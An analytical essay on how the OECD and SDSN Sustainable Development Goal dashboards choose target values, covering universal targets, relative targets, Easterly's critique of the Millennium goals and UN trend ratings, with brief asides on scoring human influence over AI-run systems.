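# How Sustainable Development Goal dashboards set target values, and what this suggests for scoring human influence over AI-run systems

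## What the two dashboards measure and why target values are missing

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 broad aims, such as ending poverty and protecting the oceans, that all United Nations (UN) member states adopted in September 2015 and committed to reaching by 2030. An SDG dashboard is a published set of scores that shows how close each country is to meeting them. Two organisations produce dashboards that compare countries across all 17 goals. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, covers its own members. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), a UN-backed network of universities and research centres, covers the world. Both score a country on each statistic by its distance from a target value. The UN text often gives no such value, so the OECD and the SDSN have to supply one.

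### Goals, targets and indicators

The UN framework divides its 17 goals into 169 more specific targets and tracks the targets with statistics called indicators. Governments negotiated the targets. Separately, a UN group made up mainly of national statisticians drew up the indicators, finishing in 2017 with a list of 244, or 232 without repeats (OECD, 2019). By 2022, when the OECD published *The Short and Winding Road to 2030*, the list had 231 different indicators, with only one for most targets.

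Some targets name a number. Under Goal 3, on health, target 3.2 has all countries aiming for neonatal mortality (deaths in the first four weeks of life) of at most 12 per 1,000 live births and under-5 mortality of at most 25. In *The methodology behind measuring distance to the SDG targets* (2019), the OECD uses this as its example of a value taken straight from the UN text, though it loosely describes the 12 as a limit on infant mortality rather than neonatal mortality. In the list of values it actually applied, the OECD has 12 for neonatal mortality and 15 for infant mortality, and the 15 appears nowhere in the target. So even a numbered target can need adapting to fit the available statistic. Still, a number in the text lets anyone check which countries have met it. According to the UN Secretary-General's *SG Progress Report 2026* (2026), 134 countries had met the under-5 target by 2024,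 and six more should do so by 2030.

Other targets name no number. Target 12.5, under the goal on responsible consumption and production, is about "substantially reducing waste generation", in the OECD's paraphrase, but a cut of 10 percent and a cut of 50 percent could both count as substantial. The OECD tracks this target with the share of municipal waste that a country recycles or composts, and the target's wording doesn't specify what share would be enough. Someone has to decide what counts as meeting target 12.5 before anyone can count the countries that have met it.

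Some of this vagueness was deliberate. The governments agreed that each would set its own national targets, guided by the global ambition but allowing for national conditions. The OECD also attributes the vagueness to the drafting process, which was driven by politics, lacked a conceptual framework and produced a mix of targets. Some concern inputs such as health financing, some concern outputs such as vaccines, and some concern outcomes such as early deaths. About a third are what the UN calls means of implementation, which are the aid, finance and policy meant to make the other targets achievable. Such a mixed list was unlikely to provide a usable target value for every statistic later attached to it.

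### Distance to target

The target value is the number on an indicator that counts as full achievement. Distance to target is the gap between that number and where the country stands now. If higher is better,

distance = target value − current value

and if lower is better, the two terms swap places. Take waste again. In the OECD's 2019 figures its members recovered 34.20 percent of municipal waste on average. The target value, which the OECD took from its best-performing members because the UN text had none, was 57.66 percent. The distance is 57.66 − 34.20 = 23.46 percentage points. For neonatal mortality the OECD average was 3.41 deaths per 1,000 against a target value of 12, so the subtraction gives −8.59. The OECD reads a negative result as a target already met and shows it as zero. Both organisations then convert the gaps to a common scale, since percentage points of waste and deaths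 per 1,000 births do not add up to anything.

Without the target of 57.66, the 34.20 is still a valid statistic, but the distance to the target is undefined, which is different from being zero or large. Better recycling data would not fix this, because setting a target requires a decision about how much recycling is enough.

Statisticians can still assess progress without a target value. Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau sorts its objectives into those with a number and those with only a desired direction, and for the second group it checks whether the country is moving the right way. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, likewise separates indicators with a target level from those without one when it grades trends. A government can use these methods to see whether things are getting better, but not whether it is further behind on waste than on smoking, for example, and that kind of comparison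 is much of what a dashboard is for.

### The OECD study

The OECD's Statistics and Data Directorate released a pilot study in 2016 and a larger, revised version in June 2017. *Measuring Distance to the SDG Targets 2019* added indicators and a first look at trends, and the fourth edition, *The Short and Winding Road to 2030*, followed in 2022. There does not seem to be a fifth edition. The OECD now shows distances to the targets on a website, the OECD Hub on Sustainable Development Goals, and in September 2025 it published a brief, *Mind the SDG data gaps*, on what it still cannot measure.

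The study covers only OECD members, of which there were 36 in the 2019 edition, though the OECD's topic page describes work to adapt the method for non-members. For each member, the OECD publishes the distance from each target it can assess, averages by goal, recent trends, a country profile and an account of the missing data. It advises governments to look at individual targets and be wary of the averages, since a good average for a goal can hide one very bad result. The main finding on the topic page is that the OECD area as a whole has met or nearly met 28 of the 112 targets the OECD could assess.

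National governments are the main users. Belgium, the Czech Republic, Poland, Slovenia, the Slovak Republic and Sweden quoted the 2016 or 2017 results in their Voluntary National Reviews, the progress reports that countries present at the UN. Statistics Netherlands drew on the study for two of its own reports, and the Czech government used it to look for gaps in its national plan. This is the OECD's own account, and a quotation in a government report may not have changed much. The study had more influence in the Slovak Republic, where the government worked with the OECD on a national framework whose 2030 targets rest on the study's method and data. A target value that statisticians choose in order to calculate a distance may therefore become a government commitment, which is a good reason to examine how they chose it.

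### The SDG Index

The SDSN's index grew out of a 2015 study by Christian Kroll for the German Bertelsmann Foundation. In *Preliminary Sustainable Development Goal (SDG) Index and Dashboard*, Sachs, Schmidt-Traub and Durand-Delacre (2016) credit Kroll with the first SDG Index, which covered OECD countries. They propose an index of 39 indicators for both rich and poor countries and stress that it is unofficial.

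The draft index gave each country a percentile rank on each indicator, with 100 for the best performer whatever its actual level, so it did not measure distance from a target. This avoids the problem of missing target values, since a ranking needs none. But on each indicator, some country scores 100 even if the whole world is doing badly, and a country can lose points because others improved. The draft's companion dashboard did need thresholds, because it coloured countries green, yellow or red according to how much effort they still had to make. The SDSN has since added target values to the index too. Its *Methodology* (2026) gives each indicator an upper bound, its name for the target value, and treats the difference between a country's score and 100 as the distance left to cover.

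The first full edition came out in 2016, and the SDSN released the eleventh on 23 June 2026 (*Now available*, 2026). It profiles all 193 UN member states, using 101 indicators worldwide and 22 more for OECD countries, where the data are better. *The SDG Index and Dashboards* (Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues, 2026) ranks only 169 countries, because the SDSN generally leaves out those that lack data on more than a fifth of the indicators. On a scale where 100 means full achievement, Finland comes first with 87.4 and South Sudan last with 39.9. The SDSN also publishes traffic-light colours for each goal, arrows for trends, maps, the underlying database and a separate index of the effects that countries have on each other.

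The SDSN interprets the UN framework more loosely than the OECD does. The OECD starts from the UN's list of indicators and departs from it reluctantly. The SDSN takes around a third of its data from less traditional sources, such as Gallup's opinion polls and campaign groups like Oxfam, and combines everything into one number per country. *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (Sachs, Lafortune and colleagues, 2026) still calls the result a complement to the official indicators.

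Its users are more varied too. Fuller and colleagues report that Voluntary National Reviews have cited the global, regional and local editions many times, and that in 2021 the European Parliament's research service listed the index among the most useful for policymaking. The SDSN prepares a yearly European edition with the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of unions, employers and other groups, and has worked with partners on editions for countries including Benin, Brazil and Uzbekistan. This evidence also comes from the people who make the index.

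### How many target values are missing

The 2019 edition of the OECD study has the clearest count. Of the 244 indicators on the UN list, 112 dropped out because too few OECD countries had data. For the remaining 132, the OECD looked for a target value in the wording of the goals:

| | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Fixed number in the UN text (such as 12 deaths per 1,000) | 47 |
| Change from a starting point in the UN text (such as halving poverty) | 5 |
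| No target value in the UN text | 80 |
| Total | 132 |

The UN text supplied target values for 52 indicators and none for the other 80, or 61 percent. The OECD took values for 57 of those 80 from agreements, expert advice or the results of its leading members, and left the other 23 unscored. It could therefore measure a distance for 109 indicators, just over half of which use a target value that governments did not write into the goals.

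The SDSN's results show no such gap because it includes an indicator only if it can define optimal performance, which leaves out any statistic with no defensible target value. Unlike readers of the OECD study, readers of the SDG Index therefore mostly cannot see what went unscored.

Statistics on the goals have improved enormously, but target values have not kept up. The UN's database held about 330,000 data points on roughly half the indicators in 2016, and by March 2026 it held over 3 million on nearly all of them. In 2019 the OECD had data on 105 of the 169 targets and could measure the distance to 87 of those, or 83 percent. In its 2025 brief it had data on 146 and could measure the distance to 118 on average across its members, or 81 percent. The two counts may follow slightly different rules, so the small drop means little, but better data seems to have done almost nothing to raise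 the share of targets with data for which a distance can be measured.

### Human influence over AI-run systems

Anyone who wants to score societies on human influence over AI-run systems faces the same lack of target values. An AI-run system is an institution or process, such as a benefits office or a market, in which AI makes or largely determines the decisions. Human influence is people's ability to change what such a system does, whether or not they make each decision themselves. Suppose a statistician measured it by the share of a benefits office's decisions that claimants can get a person to reopen, and found that a country stood at 40 percent (an invented figure). To calculate the country's distance from a target, the statistician would also need a target value, and there appears to be no agreed one. In one way this is worse than the case of waste, where governments had at least agreed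 on a direction and their statisticians on a list of indicators. One official statistic that may bear on human influence is employees' pay as a share of GDP, since it partly reflects how much an economy still depends on human work. It is already on the UN list, but the OECD gives it no target value, reasoning that no single figure would suit every country.

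## Deciding which indicators can carry a target value

For every indicator, the OECD's statisticians try the possible sources of a target value in a set order and use the first that works. If none does, they leave the indicator unscored, as they did with labour's share of GDP. The SDSN also works down a list, but with different sources in a different order, so the two organisations can set different target values for the same statistic.

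### The two procedures

Both organisations check the data first. In 2019 the OECD required figures for at least 20 of its members, including at least one outside the EU, and allowed only one data series per indicator. The UN database holds as many as 17 series for a single indicator, so the OECD had to choose among them. For vaccination, the database has separate coverage rates for three vaccines, and the OECD uses the lowest rate in each country because the share of people who have had all three can't be higher than that. The SDSN requires data for at least 80 percent of UN members with more than a million people. It also requires an indicator to be relevant worldwide, statistically sound and up to date, and to have a definable best value.

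The OECD then looks for a target value in the UN text, which may give a fixed number or a change from the country's starting level. If it finds neither, it turns to international agreements, expert advice and established good practice. Examples include the World Health Organization's limit of 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air and the International Renewable Energy Agency's aim of doubling the share of renewables in energy use. If these sources provide no target value either, the OECD uses the 90th percentile of its members in 2010, a level that only about a tenth of them had beaten. It does this only when it is clear whether higher or lower values are better. If that is unclear, the indicator gets no target value.

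The SDSN first takes target values from the UN text, but only absolute ones, such as zero poverty or universal school completion. It then applies the principle "leave no one behind" and sets the target value at universal access or zero deprivation. Third, it looks for a science-based value, such as the zero carbon dioxide emissions needed by 2050 to keep warming within 1.5°C. For all other indicators, it averages the top five performers.

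| Step | OECD, 2019 (class and number of indicators) | SDSN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | UN text: fixed number (A1, 47) or change from a starting point (A2, 5) | UN text: fixed value only |
| 2 | Agreement or expert advice: fixed number (B1, 19) or change from a starting point (B2, 2) | Universal access or zero deprivation |
| 3 | 90th percentile of OECD countries in 2010 (C, 36) | Science-based value for 2030 or later |
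| 4 | No target value (D, 23) | Average of the top five performers |

Suppose an indicator measures the share of households with some basic service. The UN text gives no number for it, an international agreement recommends 90 percent, and the leading countries are at 97 percent (all figures are invented). The OECD would set the target at 90, because it prefers an agreement to a benchmark based on its leading members. The SDSN would set it at 100, because it ranks universal access above expert advice. Without the agreement, the OECD would use 97 and the SDSN would still use 100. A country at 90 percent could therefore have met the target or be 7 or 10 points short of it, depending on which organisation sets the target and whether the agreement exists.

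The OECD also wants target values to be for 2030, whereas the SDSN accepts later dates. If the target value is zero carbon dioxide emissions, a country exactly on course to reach it by 2050 would still be well short in 2030.

The source of a target value also affects how hard it is to reach. The OECD measured how far its members were from the target values, in standard deviations of each indicator across OECD countries. The median distance was 0.6 for values from the UN text, 0.9 for values from agreements and experts, and 1.1 for values based on the leading members' performance. The OECD concludes that the values it added are generally more ambitious than those in the goals. This may explain only part of the gap, because the indicators differ too, and rich countries are bound to be close to a target like ending extreme poverty. Still, a country can look worse where governments left the text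 vague, partly because statisticians then chose a harder number.

### Indicators with no clear direction

An indicator has a normative direction if a higher value is clearly better or clearly worse. Child mortality has one, but tax revenue as a share of GDP arguably does not. A government that collects 10 percent probably cannot pay for its schools, yet 60 percent is not necessarily better than 40.

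The OECD doesn't need to know which direction is better for an indicator if an agreement supplies the target value. When it bases the target on the leading countries instead, it has to know whether high or low values are better to identify them. The 23 indicators in class D have neither an agreed number nor a clear direction, so the OECD reports the members' average values for them and leaves them out of its normalised results (the distances on a common scale and the averages built from them). This seems right, because any score for these indicators would depend on a direction that the OECD had made up, and few readers would notice that once the score was averaged into the result for a goal.

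The SDSN's requirement that an indicator have a definable best value serves much the same purpose at the selection stage. McArthur and Rasmussen (2019), in *Classifying Sustainable Development Goal trajectories*, apply a similar test to the targets themselves, calling a target measurable only if it has an identifiable outcome and an objective direction of progress. Where a target's wording falls short, they try to supply a substitute, such as halving the homicide rate for the target on reducing violence, but they judge 16 targets too subjective for this. One is target 12.2, on the efficient use of natural resources, for which they think even the desirable direction probably varies by resource.

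The UN's statisticians are much less cautious. The annex to the United Nations' *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2026) gives almost every data series a desired direction. That direction is up for labour's share of GDP, which the OECD would not score, and also for tax revenue as a share of GDP and consumer price inflation. Few economists would call higher inflation an improvement without knowing how high it already was.

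For some indicators the best value lies in the middle. The *2024 SDG Gender Index* (2024), published by Equal Measures 2030, a coalition that tracks gender equality across the goals, gives a parliament full marks if women hold between 45 and 55 percent of the seats. It applies the same band to ministerial posts and to delegations at the UN climate conferences. Under the UN's annex, the share of women in parliament should increase. Under both approaches, a country at 30 percent should have more women in parliament. At 60 percent, an increase would still count as progress under the UN's annex, but the country is already above the band. The obvious measure of distance from a band is the gap to the nearer edge, which is 15 points at 30 percent and 5 points at 60 percent. A band is also more practical than an exact target of 50 percent, because a country doesn't lose its full score whenever a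 seat changes hands.

It is also easy to get an indicator's direction wrong. In the index's published list of target values, the target for the share of women who report that government corruption is *not* widespread is 0. Taken literally, this target gives the best score to a country where every woman thinks government corruption is widespread. It is presumably a misprint. The direction would be harder to get right for a count of how often people overturn an AI-run system's decisions, because a low count could mean that the decisions are good or that appealing is hopeless.

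### Targets relative to a starting point

Target 1.2 calls on countries to halve poverty as each defines it nationally. A country that starts at 20 percent has to reach 10, and one that starts at 6 has to reach 3. Because each country has its own target value, comparisons can look odd. If the first country gets down to 9 percent and the second to 4, the dashboard will show that the first has met its target and the second has not, though the second's poverty rate is less than half the first's.

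By McArthur and Rasmussen's count, 35 of the 169 targets concern outcomes within a country and are specific enough to assess as written. Twenty-seven of these apply the same standard everywhere, and eight depend on where the country stood in 2015. One of the eight is target 3.4, which calls for a one-third cut in early deaths from chronic conditions such as cancer and heart disease. McArthur and Rasmussen report that the SDSN replaced this with a fixed threshold on its dashboard. It counted a country as having achieved the target if at most 15 percent of 30-year-olds would die of these conditions before turning 70. (This is an easier standard than the SDSN's target value, which a country needs to reach to score 100.)

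Canada was already below 15 percent, so it had nothing left to do. McArthur and Rasmussen instead measured Canada against a one-third cut from its own starting point. On its current course, it would have 172 such deaths per 100,000 people aged 30 to 70 in 2030, when it needed to have 142. They estimate the shortfall at about 44,000 lives between 2019 and 2030.

A fixed value is better for comparing countries, while a relative one requires even the best performers to improve. But relative targets can make large gains look small. McArthur and Rasmussen give the example of one indicator that starts 100 km from its target and covers 40 km, and another that starts 10 km away and covers 6 km. The second gets the better rating on their scale because it has covered 60 percent of its distance, compared with 40 percent for the first.

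### Easterly's case against the Millennium targets

This problem caused a dispute over the Millennium Development Goals, the goals for developing countries that ran until 2015 and were replaced by the SDGs. By the mid-2000s, the UN, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund were all reporting that sub-Saharan Africa would miss every one of them. In *How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa*, William Easterly (2009) argued that much of this failure came from the form of the targets. A target can specify a level or a change, measure change in percentage points or proportionally, and count the people who have something or those who lack it. Easterly argued that the designers made these choices differently from one goal to the next, and that each time the result made Africa look worse.

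The poverty goal was to halve the poverty rate between 1990 and 2015. Easterly imagines Latin America cutting its rate from 10 to 5 percent and Africa cutting its rate from 50 to 35 percent. Only Latin America meets the goal, although Africa has lifted three times as large a share of its people out of poverty. He points out that a proportional target makes sense only if lifting one percent of the population out of poverty counts for less where poverty is more common, and he could find nobody defending that assumption.

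A proportional cut is also harder to achieve from a high starting point. Incomes within a country roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In a very poor country, the poverty line runs through the middle of the curve, so when growth shifts the whole curve upwards, a large part of it stays below the line. In a middle-income country, the line runs through the thin tail, and the same growth lifts most of that tail above it. In Easterly's simulation, each 1 percent of growth in average income cuts the poverty rate by about 0.5 percent in the poorest countries and about 4 percent in the richest. In 2006 African economies grew by 5.4 percent, which a panel of eminent politicians called far short of the 7 percent they said Africa needed. If that growth had lasted a decade, the decade would have ranked in the top fifth of all those that any country had between 1965 and 2005.

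The goal for primary schooling was a level of 100% completion by 2015. At *Are the Millennium Development Goals Unfair to Africa?* (2008), a public Brookings Institution discussion of an earlier version of the paper, Easterly compared this to a race in which one runner starts several hundred yards behind and is then blamed for losing. He also complained that a campaign announced in 2000 measured progress from 1990, which counted a bad decade against Africa before the campaign had begun. In 2003, the World Bank described Burkina Faso as seriously off track on schooling, though the country had expanded its schools more than twice as fast as Western countries did at a comparable stage.

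Even the choice between counting people with clean water and counting people without it can change which country appears to have improved more. Suppose coverage rises from 40 to 60 percent in one country and from 80 to 90 percent in another. The first country has the larger proportional rise in the share of people with clean water (a half against an eighth), but the second has the larger proportional fall in the share without it (a half against a third).

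Easterly anticipates the objection that the goals were meant to attract attention and aid, so judging them as measurements misses the point. He grants that they attracted both, but answers that a statement that Africa is failing evaluates performance whatever its purpose, and that good intentions do not excuse bad measurement. His answer works well against the reports he quotes, but less well against the goals themselves, which contained nothing about ranking regions.

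Another reply is that a level target is not unfair, because it describes need. Doubling enrolment elsewhere in the country does not help a child who has no school to go to. McArthur and Rasmussen, who are not answering Easterly, insist on reading "universal" as 100 percent because each percentage point in a country of 50 million is half a million people. Also, no form of target is neutral. Easterly concedes that a schooling goal calling for a proportional increase in enrolment would have been biased in Africa's favour, since a large proportional increase is easiest from the lowest starting point.

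His criticism does not seem to have changed how the agencies reported. *Was Africa set up to fail on the Millennium Development Goals?* (2010), from NYU DRI, the research institute that Easterly co-directed, quoted a World Bank and IMF report from that year stating that sub-Saharan Africa still lagged on all the goals. It also quoted a UN document stating that no country in the region was on course to achieve all of them. The lesson for a modern dashboard is probably that distance to a target shows how much remains to be done but is a poor guide to how well a government is doing. To judge the government, readers need to know where the country started and how fast it is moving.

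### Judging the trend without a target value

The UN's own yearly assessment looks at speed and covers the world as a whole. If a series has a target value, the United Nations takes the average yearly growth rate since 2015, projects it to 2030, and works out how much of the original distance the world will have covered:

share covered = (projected 2030 value − starting value) ÷ (target value − starting value)

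If the series has no target value, the UN does not set one, and looks only at the yearly growth rate and whether it is in the desired direction.

| Rating | With a target value: share covered by 2030 | Without one: yearly change in the desired direction |
|---|---|---|
| On track or met | 95% or more | 2% or more |
| Moderate progress | 50% to 95% | 1.25% to 2% |
| Marginal progress | 10% to 50% | 0.5% to 1.25% |
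| Stagnation | 0% to 10% | 0% to 0.5% |
| Regression | Moving away | Wrong direction |

The two columns can give very different ratings. For example, if a service reached 40 percent of people in 2015 and 50 percent in 2024, it grew by about 2.5 percent a year and at that pace will reach 58 percent by 2030. With a target value of 100 percent, it will have covered 18 of the 60 points needed, or 30 percent, which is rated as marginal progress. Without a target value, growth of 2.5 percent a year is enough for the top rating.

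The 2 percent rule amounts to a target value. Over 15 years, growth of 2 percent a year produces an increase of about 35 percent, and a yearly fall of 2 percent produces a cut of about 26 percent. The UN therefore gives every series without a numerical target the same relative target, whether it measures forest area or internet use. The technical note gives no reason for choosing 2 percent, and the United Nations' *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2024) used the same figure. The rule also has the flaw that Easterly found in proportional targets. Growth of 2 percent a year takes little effort when a series starts very low, but a series at 95 percent would hit the 100 percent ceiling within three years.

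Some of the UN's regional commissions fill in missing target values. They find the region's best performers, average their rates of change, and calculate where the whole region would be in 2030 at that pace. The UN does not do this globally, because countries differ too much for the best performers' pace to be realistic and because many series have too little data. It does let experts override calculated ratings. Target 2.5, on the genetic diversity of crops and farm animals, would have been rated on track under the growth rule. The agency responsible for the data said that the world was still far from maintaining that diversity, and the UN lowered the rating to moderate progress.

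That adjustment did not change the headline figure. According to the United Nations' *SDGs Report Key Messages 2026* (2026), 36 percent of the 139 targets with trend data are on track or making moderate progress. This figure combines targets that have a number to reach with targets that only require the statistics to move fast enough in the right direction.

### Policies adopted and outcomes

The growth rule gave a wrong result for target 2.5 partly because it was applied to the UN's count of plant samples held in gene banks, which can rise every year while breeds of farm animal die out. When the OECD scored the same target in 2022 using data on local livestock breeds at risk of extinction, its member countries were further from it than from any other target.

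The OECD separates indicators into inputs, such as money; processes, such as passing a law; outputs, such as the area of protected land; and outcomes. On biodiversity, its members did well on all but outcomes. Almost all had adopted laws against invasive species and implemented international agreements against illegal fishing. By 2020, 27 members had protected at least 17 percent of their land, and 20 had protected at least 10 percent of their coasts and seas. But biodiversity was declining in more than two-thirds of OECD countries.

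These figures show that a score for adopting policies cannot stand in for a score on the state of nature, and that averaging the two will make most rich countries look better than they should. The figures don't prove that the policies failed, because species recover slowly, the data lag by years, and the decline might have been worse without the laws. The OECD also found loopholes in every member's rules on illegal fishing, so a country can get a "yes" for having rules even if much of its enforcement is weak.

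Dashboards may also contain too many policy measures, because target values are often easier to set for policies than for outcomes. Many policy measures are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has passed a particular law, and the target is obviously yes. For an outcome like species loss, someone has to decide how much is acceptable. A rule that admits only indicators with a defensible target value will therefore tend to include laws and exclude some of the results those laws were meant to achieve. With AI-run systems, it would be easy to score countries on whether claimants have a legal right to human review, and much harder to score them on whether claimants can actually get a wrong decision changed.

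McArthur and Rasmussen deal with this by first setting aside all policy targets, meaning those about finance, planning or regulation, and keeping the 94 that concern outcomes within a country. Under target 12.4, on chemicals and waste, they prefer to measure hazardous waste per person rather than whether governments have submitted the reports that treaties require. The OECD keeps both policy and outcome measures in its study but wants whatever replaces the SDGs after 2030 to report them separately.

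## Using universal access or zero deprivation as the target

Target values are usually harder to set for outcomes than for policies, but some outcomes are easy. If everyone should have clean water, the target value is 100 percent. A universal target is a target value of full coverage or zero deprivation. The SDSN justifies universal targets with the promise to "leave no one behind" in the 2030 Agenda, the UN document that contains the goals.

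### From a promise to a target value

The United Nations still calls this the core promise of the Agenda. David Donoghue, an Irish diplomat who co-led the negotiations over the goals, pairs it with a promise to "reach the furthest behind first" in his foreword to Lafortune and Fuller's *Europe Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026). Neither promise contains a number, and the first could mean at least two things, that everybody should get above some minimum or that the gaps between groups should close. A country can have no gap in access to electricity because nobody has it, and can still be very unequal when everyone does. The SDSN uses the first meaning to set target values in the SDG Index, and relies more on the second in a separate index for Europe.

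Governments had already included universal targets in the goals for matters such as extreme poverty and schooling. The SDG Index uses the principle to apply the same standard to indicators for which governments had set no universal target.

In the 2023 edition of the index, Fuller and colleagues listed 17 headline indicators. For four of them, the UN text and the SDSN's rule lead to these target values:

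| Indicator | Minimum owed to each person | Target value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people living on less than $2.15 a day | An income above the poverty line | 0% |
| Lower secondary completion rate | Finishing lower secondary school | 100% |
| Share of people using at least basic sanitation | A basic toilet | 100% |
| Share of people with electricity | A supply of electricity | 100% |

The national figure comes from a yes-or-no question about each person or household. If 9 million of a country's 10 million people have basic sanitation, coverage is 90 percent, and the country scores 100 only when the last million have it too. The top of the scale is therefore the minimum that a society owes each person. A score of 100 means that everyone has at least a basic toilet, not that sanitation is excellent. A right to have a person review an automated decision could be scored in the same way.

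A universal target needs an indicator that measures what people are owed. Internet access is a difficult case, since the UN text calls only for striving for universal, affordable access in the least developed countries. The SDSN's headline indicator is the share of people who use the internet, so a universal target would count people who prefer to stay offline as deprived. Kharas, McArthur and Onyechi (2024), in *Appendix for "How is the World Doing on the SDGs?"*, avoid this by counting people who can afford a connection, meaning one gigabyte of data costs them less than a tenth of their monthly spending.

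### Why nothing short of everyone

A universal target does not depend on what any country has achieved. If the five leading countries connect 90 percent of homes to some service and the target is based on their results, a country at 90 percent gets a full score even though a tenth of its homes lack the service. Under a universal target, that country and the leaders are all still 10 points short. A universal target also stays the same from year to year, so a country's distance from it changes only when its own coverage changes.

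Under a universal target, every excluded person also counts as part of the shortfall. Statisticians do not have to decide what share of the population a country may acceptably leave without water, which would be hard to explain to the people left out. Wisor (2015), in *On the rate of development progress*, defends a similar standard for international cooperation, which he would judge by how many people fall below minimal thresholds. He accepts that citizens' wider aspirations matter for national policy.

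But people count equally only within a country. A percentage point of coverage adds the same amount to the score of a country of one million as to that of a country of 100 million, where it represents a hundred times as many people. The yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how far below the minimum someone is. Lifting a family from just under the poverty line to just over it improves the score, but doubling the income of a family that remains under the line does not. A government that wants a better score therefore has an incentive to start with the people who are easiest to lift, which is close to the opposite of reaching the furthest behind first.

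### How long universal coverage would take

A World Bank team argues that some countries never had a realistic chance of meeting these targets by 2030. Mahler, Serajuddin and colleagues (2026), in *The World Is Developing at Its Slowest Pace in 75 Years*, use data going back to 1950 on six indicators: extreme poverty, life expectancy, years of schooling, women's political empowerment, electricity supply and the carbon intensity of the economy. For each one they estimate a typical path from the worst outcomes on record to the best, and how long countries have usually taken to get from one point on the path to another. A country's speed is then

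speed = years the change typically takes ÷ years the country took

In *Tracking Progress in Global Development*, Mahler and Wadhwa (2026) give the example of a cut in poverty from 20 to 15 percent that typically takes 10 years. A country that does it in five years has a speed of 2, and one that takes 20 years has a speed of 0.5.

To set a target, a government chooses a speed of progress and calculates where the country would be in the target year. The World Bank's *How should countries set realistic and ambitious development targets?* suggests using the typical speed, the country's own past speed, or the speed of a benchmark country, such as the best performer in its region. In the poverty example, a country at 20 percent in 2030 would aim for 15 percent by 2040 at the typical speed, or by 2035 at twice that speed.

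The World Bank's *Measuring development in years* compares countries with an "advanced development benchmark", the levels of the six indicators that countries typically have when they move from middle to high income. By 2023, 47 countries had reached it, and 54 were more than 100 years away at their current pace. Finland was at least 150 years of typical progress ahead of the five least developed countries.

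The figure of 54 is weaker evidence against universal targets than it looks. The benchmark isn't universal access to anything, and the count includes Russia, Venezuela and Lebanon, which are far from the benchmark mainly because they have stopped progressing. Mahler (2026) provides better evidence in *A New Framework for Measuring Progress*. He estimates that going from the worst outcomes to some of the best easily takes 75 years, even at the speed of Singapore or South Korea since the 1950s, while the goals allowed 15. He concludes that complete access to services was plausible for some countries and "virtually impossible" for others.

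Slow progress in the past decade explains only a small part of the gap between extreme poverty today and the target of zero. About 800 million people are extremely poor, and Mahler and Wadhwa estimate that there would be 150 million fewer if progress had kept its earlier pace. That would still leave about 650 million.

Mahler sets out the method's limits. It needs a lot of data, and it fails where countries have not historically made progress, as with forest cover, or where figures vary widely from year to year, as with deaths from natural disasters. It also has few examples of countries at very high levels of development from which to estimate a typical pace. The World Bank team adds that progress may be faster than the past suggests because of new technology, or slower because of climate change.

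More seriously, a pace-based target changes what a full score means. If the target is 15 percent poverty by 2040, a country that reaches it scores 100 even though nearly one in six of its people are still poor. The typical pace also reflects decades in which many governments neglected some of their people, so basing a target on it means accepting part of that neglect as normal. *Patterns of progress on the MDGs and implications for target setting post-2015*, an earlier paper on the Millennium Development Goals, looked for a compromise that would keep a common goal of zero but adjust the expected speed to each country's starting point. It found that, depending on the indicator, up to 46 percent of countries had made better progress than expected on targets they might still miss.

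The SDSN's methodology offers an answer to the charge of infeasibility, though it was not written as a reply to the World Bank. In it, the SDSN interprets the goals as "stretch targets" that draw attention to the indicators on which a country lags. On this view, the target value is a fixed point to measure from, and using it doesn't require expecting every country to reach it by 2030. Donoghue seems to agree, since he calls achieving every goal everywhere in 15 years "always a utopian aspiration".

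This defence is reasonable for the scores but works less well for the forecasts. IISD's *SDSN Report Confirms Strong Global Commitment to SDGs Despite Headwinds* reports the SDSN's projection that the world will achieve only 16 percent of the targets by 2030. Readers will take that as failure, which is an odd way to judge a target that was meant to be a stretch. The SDSN softens this by judging progress against the threshold for a green rating, which can be easier to reach than a score of 100.

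It is unclear whether impossible targets motivate governments. The World Bank team's main example is India, which set a target of ending open defecation and in 2014 launched a campaign that built over 100 million toilets in five years. The share of people practising open defecation fell from 33 to 20 percent in that time, and to around 7 percent by 2024, so India still hasn't met the target. The team uses the case to show that an ambitious target can mobilise a country and that a verdict of "not met" can hide a large achievement. Both points seem right, but we can't tell from one country, without a comparison, how much of the improvement came from the target.

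### Who the average leaves out

Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of a country's population, and 20 percent of its members have clean water, compared with 80 percent of everyone else. National coverage is 74 percent. The government then extends the network only in the majority's districts, raising the majority's coverage to 90 percent. National coverage rises to 83 percent and the country's score improves, but the minority's coverage is still 20 percent.

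A universal target eventually limits how far a country can raise its score while neglecting a minority. Even if everyone in the majority had water, national coverage would stop at 92 percent until the government reached the minority. With a target value of 90 percent, the country could score 100 without connecting one more minority household. But even with a universal target, a country can spend many years improving its score before the neglected minority makes up most of the people still without water.

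Real averages hide differences just as large. The United Nations' *No poverty* reports that in 2023, for the first time, more than half the world's people had at least one social protection benefit, such as a pension or unemployment pay. Coverage was 79.6 percent for older people and 16.7 percent for the unemployed.

The SDSN's European edition addresses this with a Leave-no-one-behind Index, which scores countries from 0 to 100 on inequality within their borders. The 2026 version has 35 indicators, covering poverty and material deprivation, income inequality and labour rights, gender inequality, and differences in access to services such as health care and education. Some measure a gap directly, including a new one on the difference in how often people at different income levels report pollution or grime.

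Lafortune and Fuller's results show that this can change a country's rank considerably. The United Kingdom is 8th of 35 countries on the European SDG Index and 21st on the Leave-no-one-behind Index, while Ireland moves up from 18th to 7th. Norway leads with 86.8, the EU average is 75.3, and Türkiye comes last with 45.9.

The index is still an average, and it covers only Europe. Finland ranks third, although the share of Finns in severe material and social deprivation has roughly tripled since 2015, from about 1 percent. Sweden ranks fourth, and its share has tripled too. An indicator that measures a gap can also improve because the better-off group becomes worse off, without any benefit to the group that was behind.

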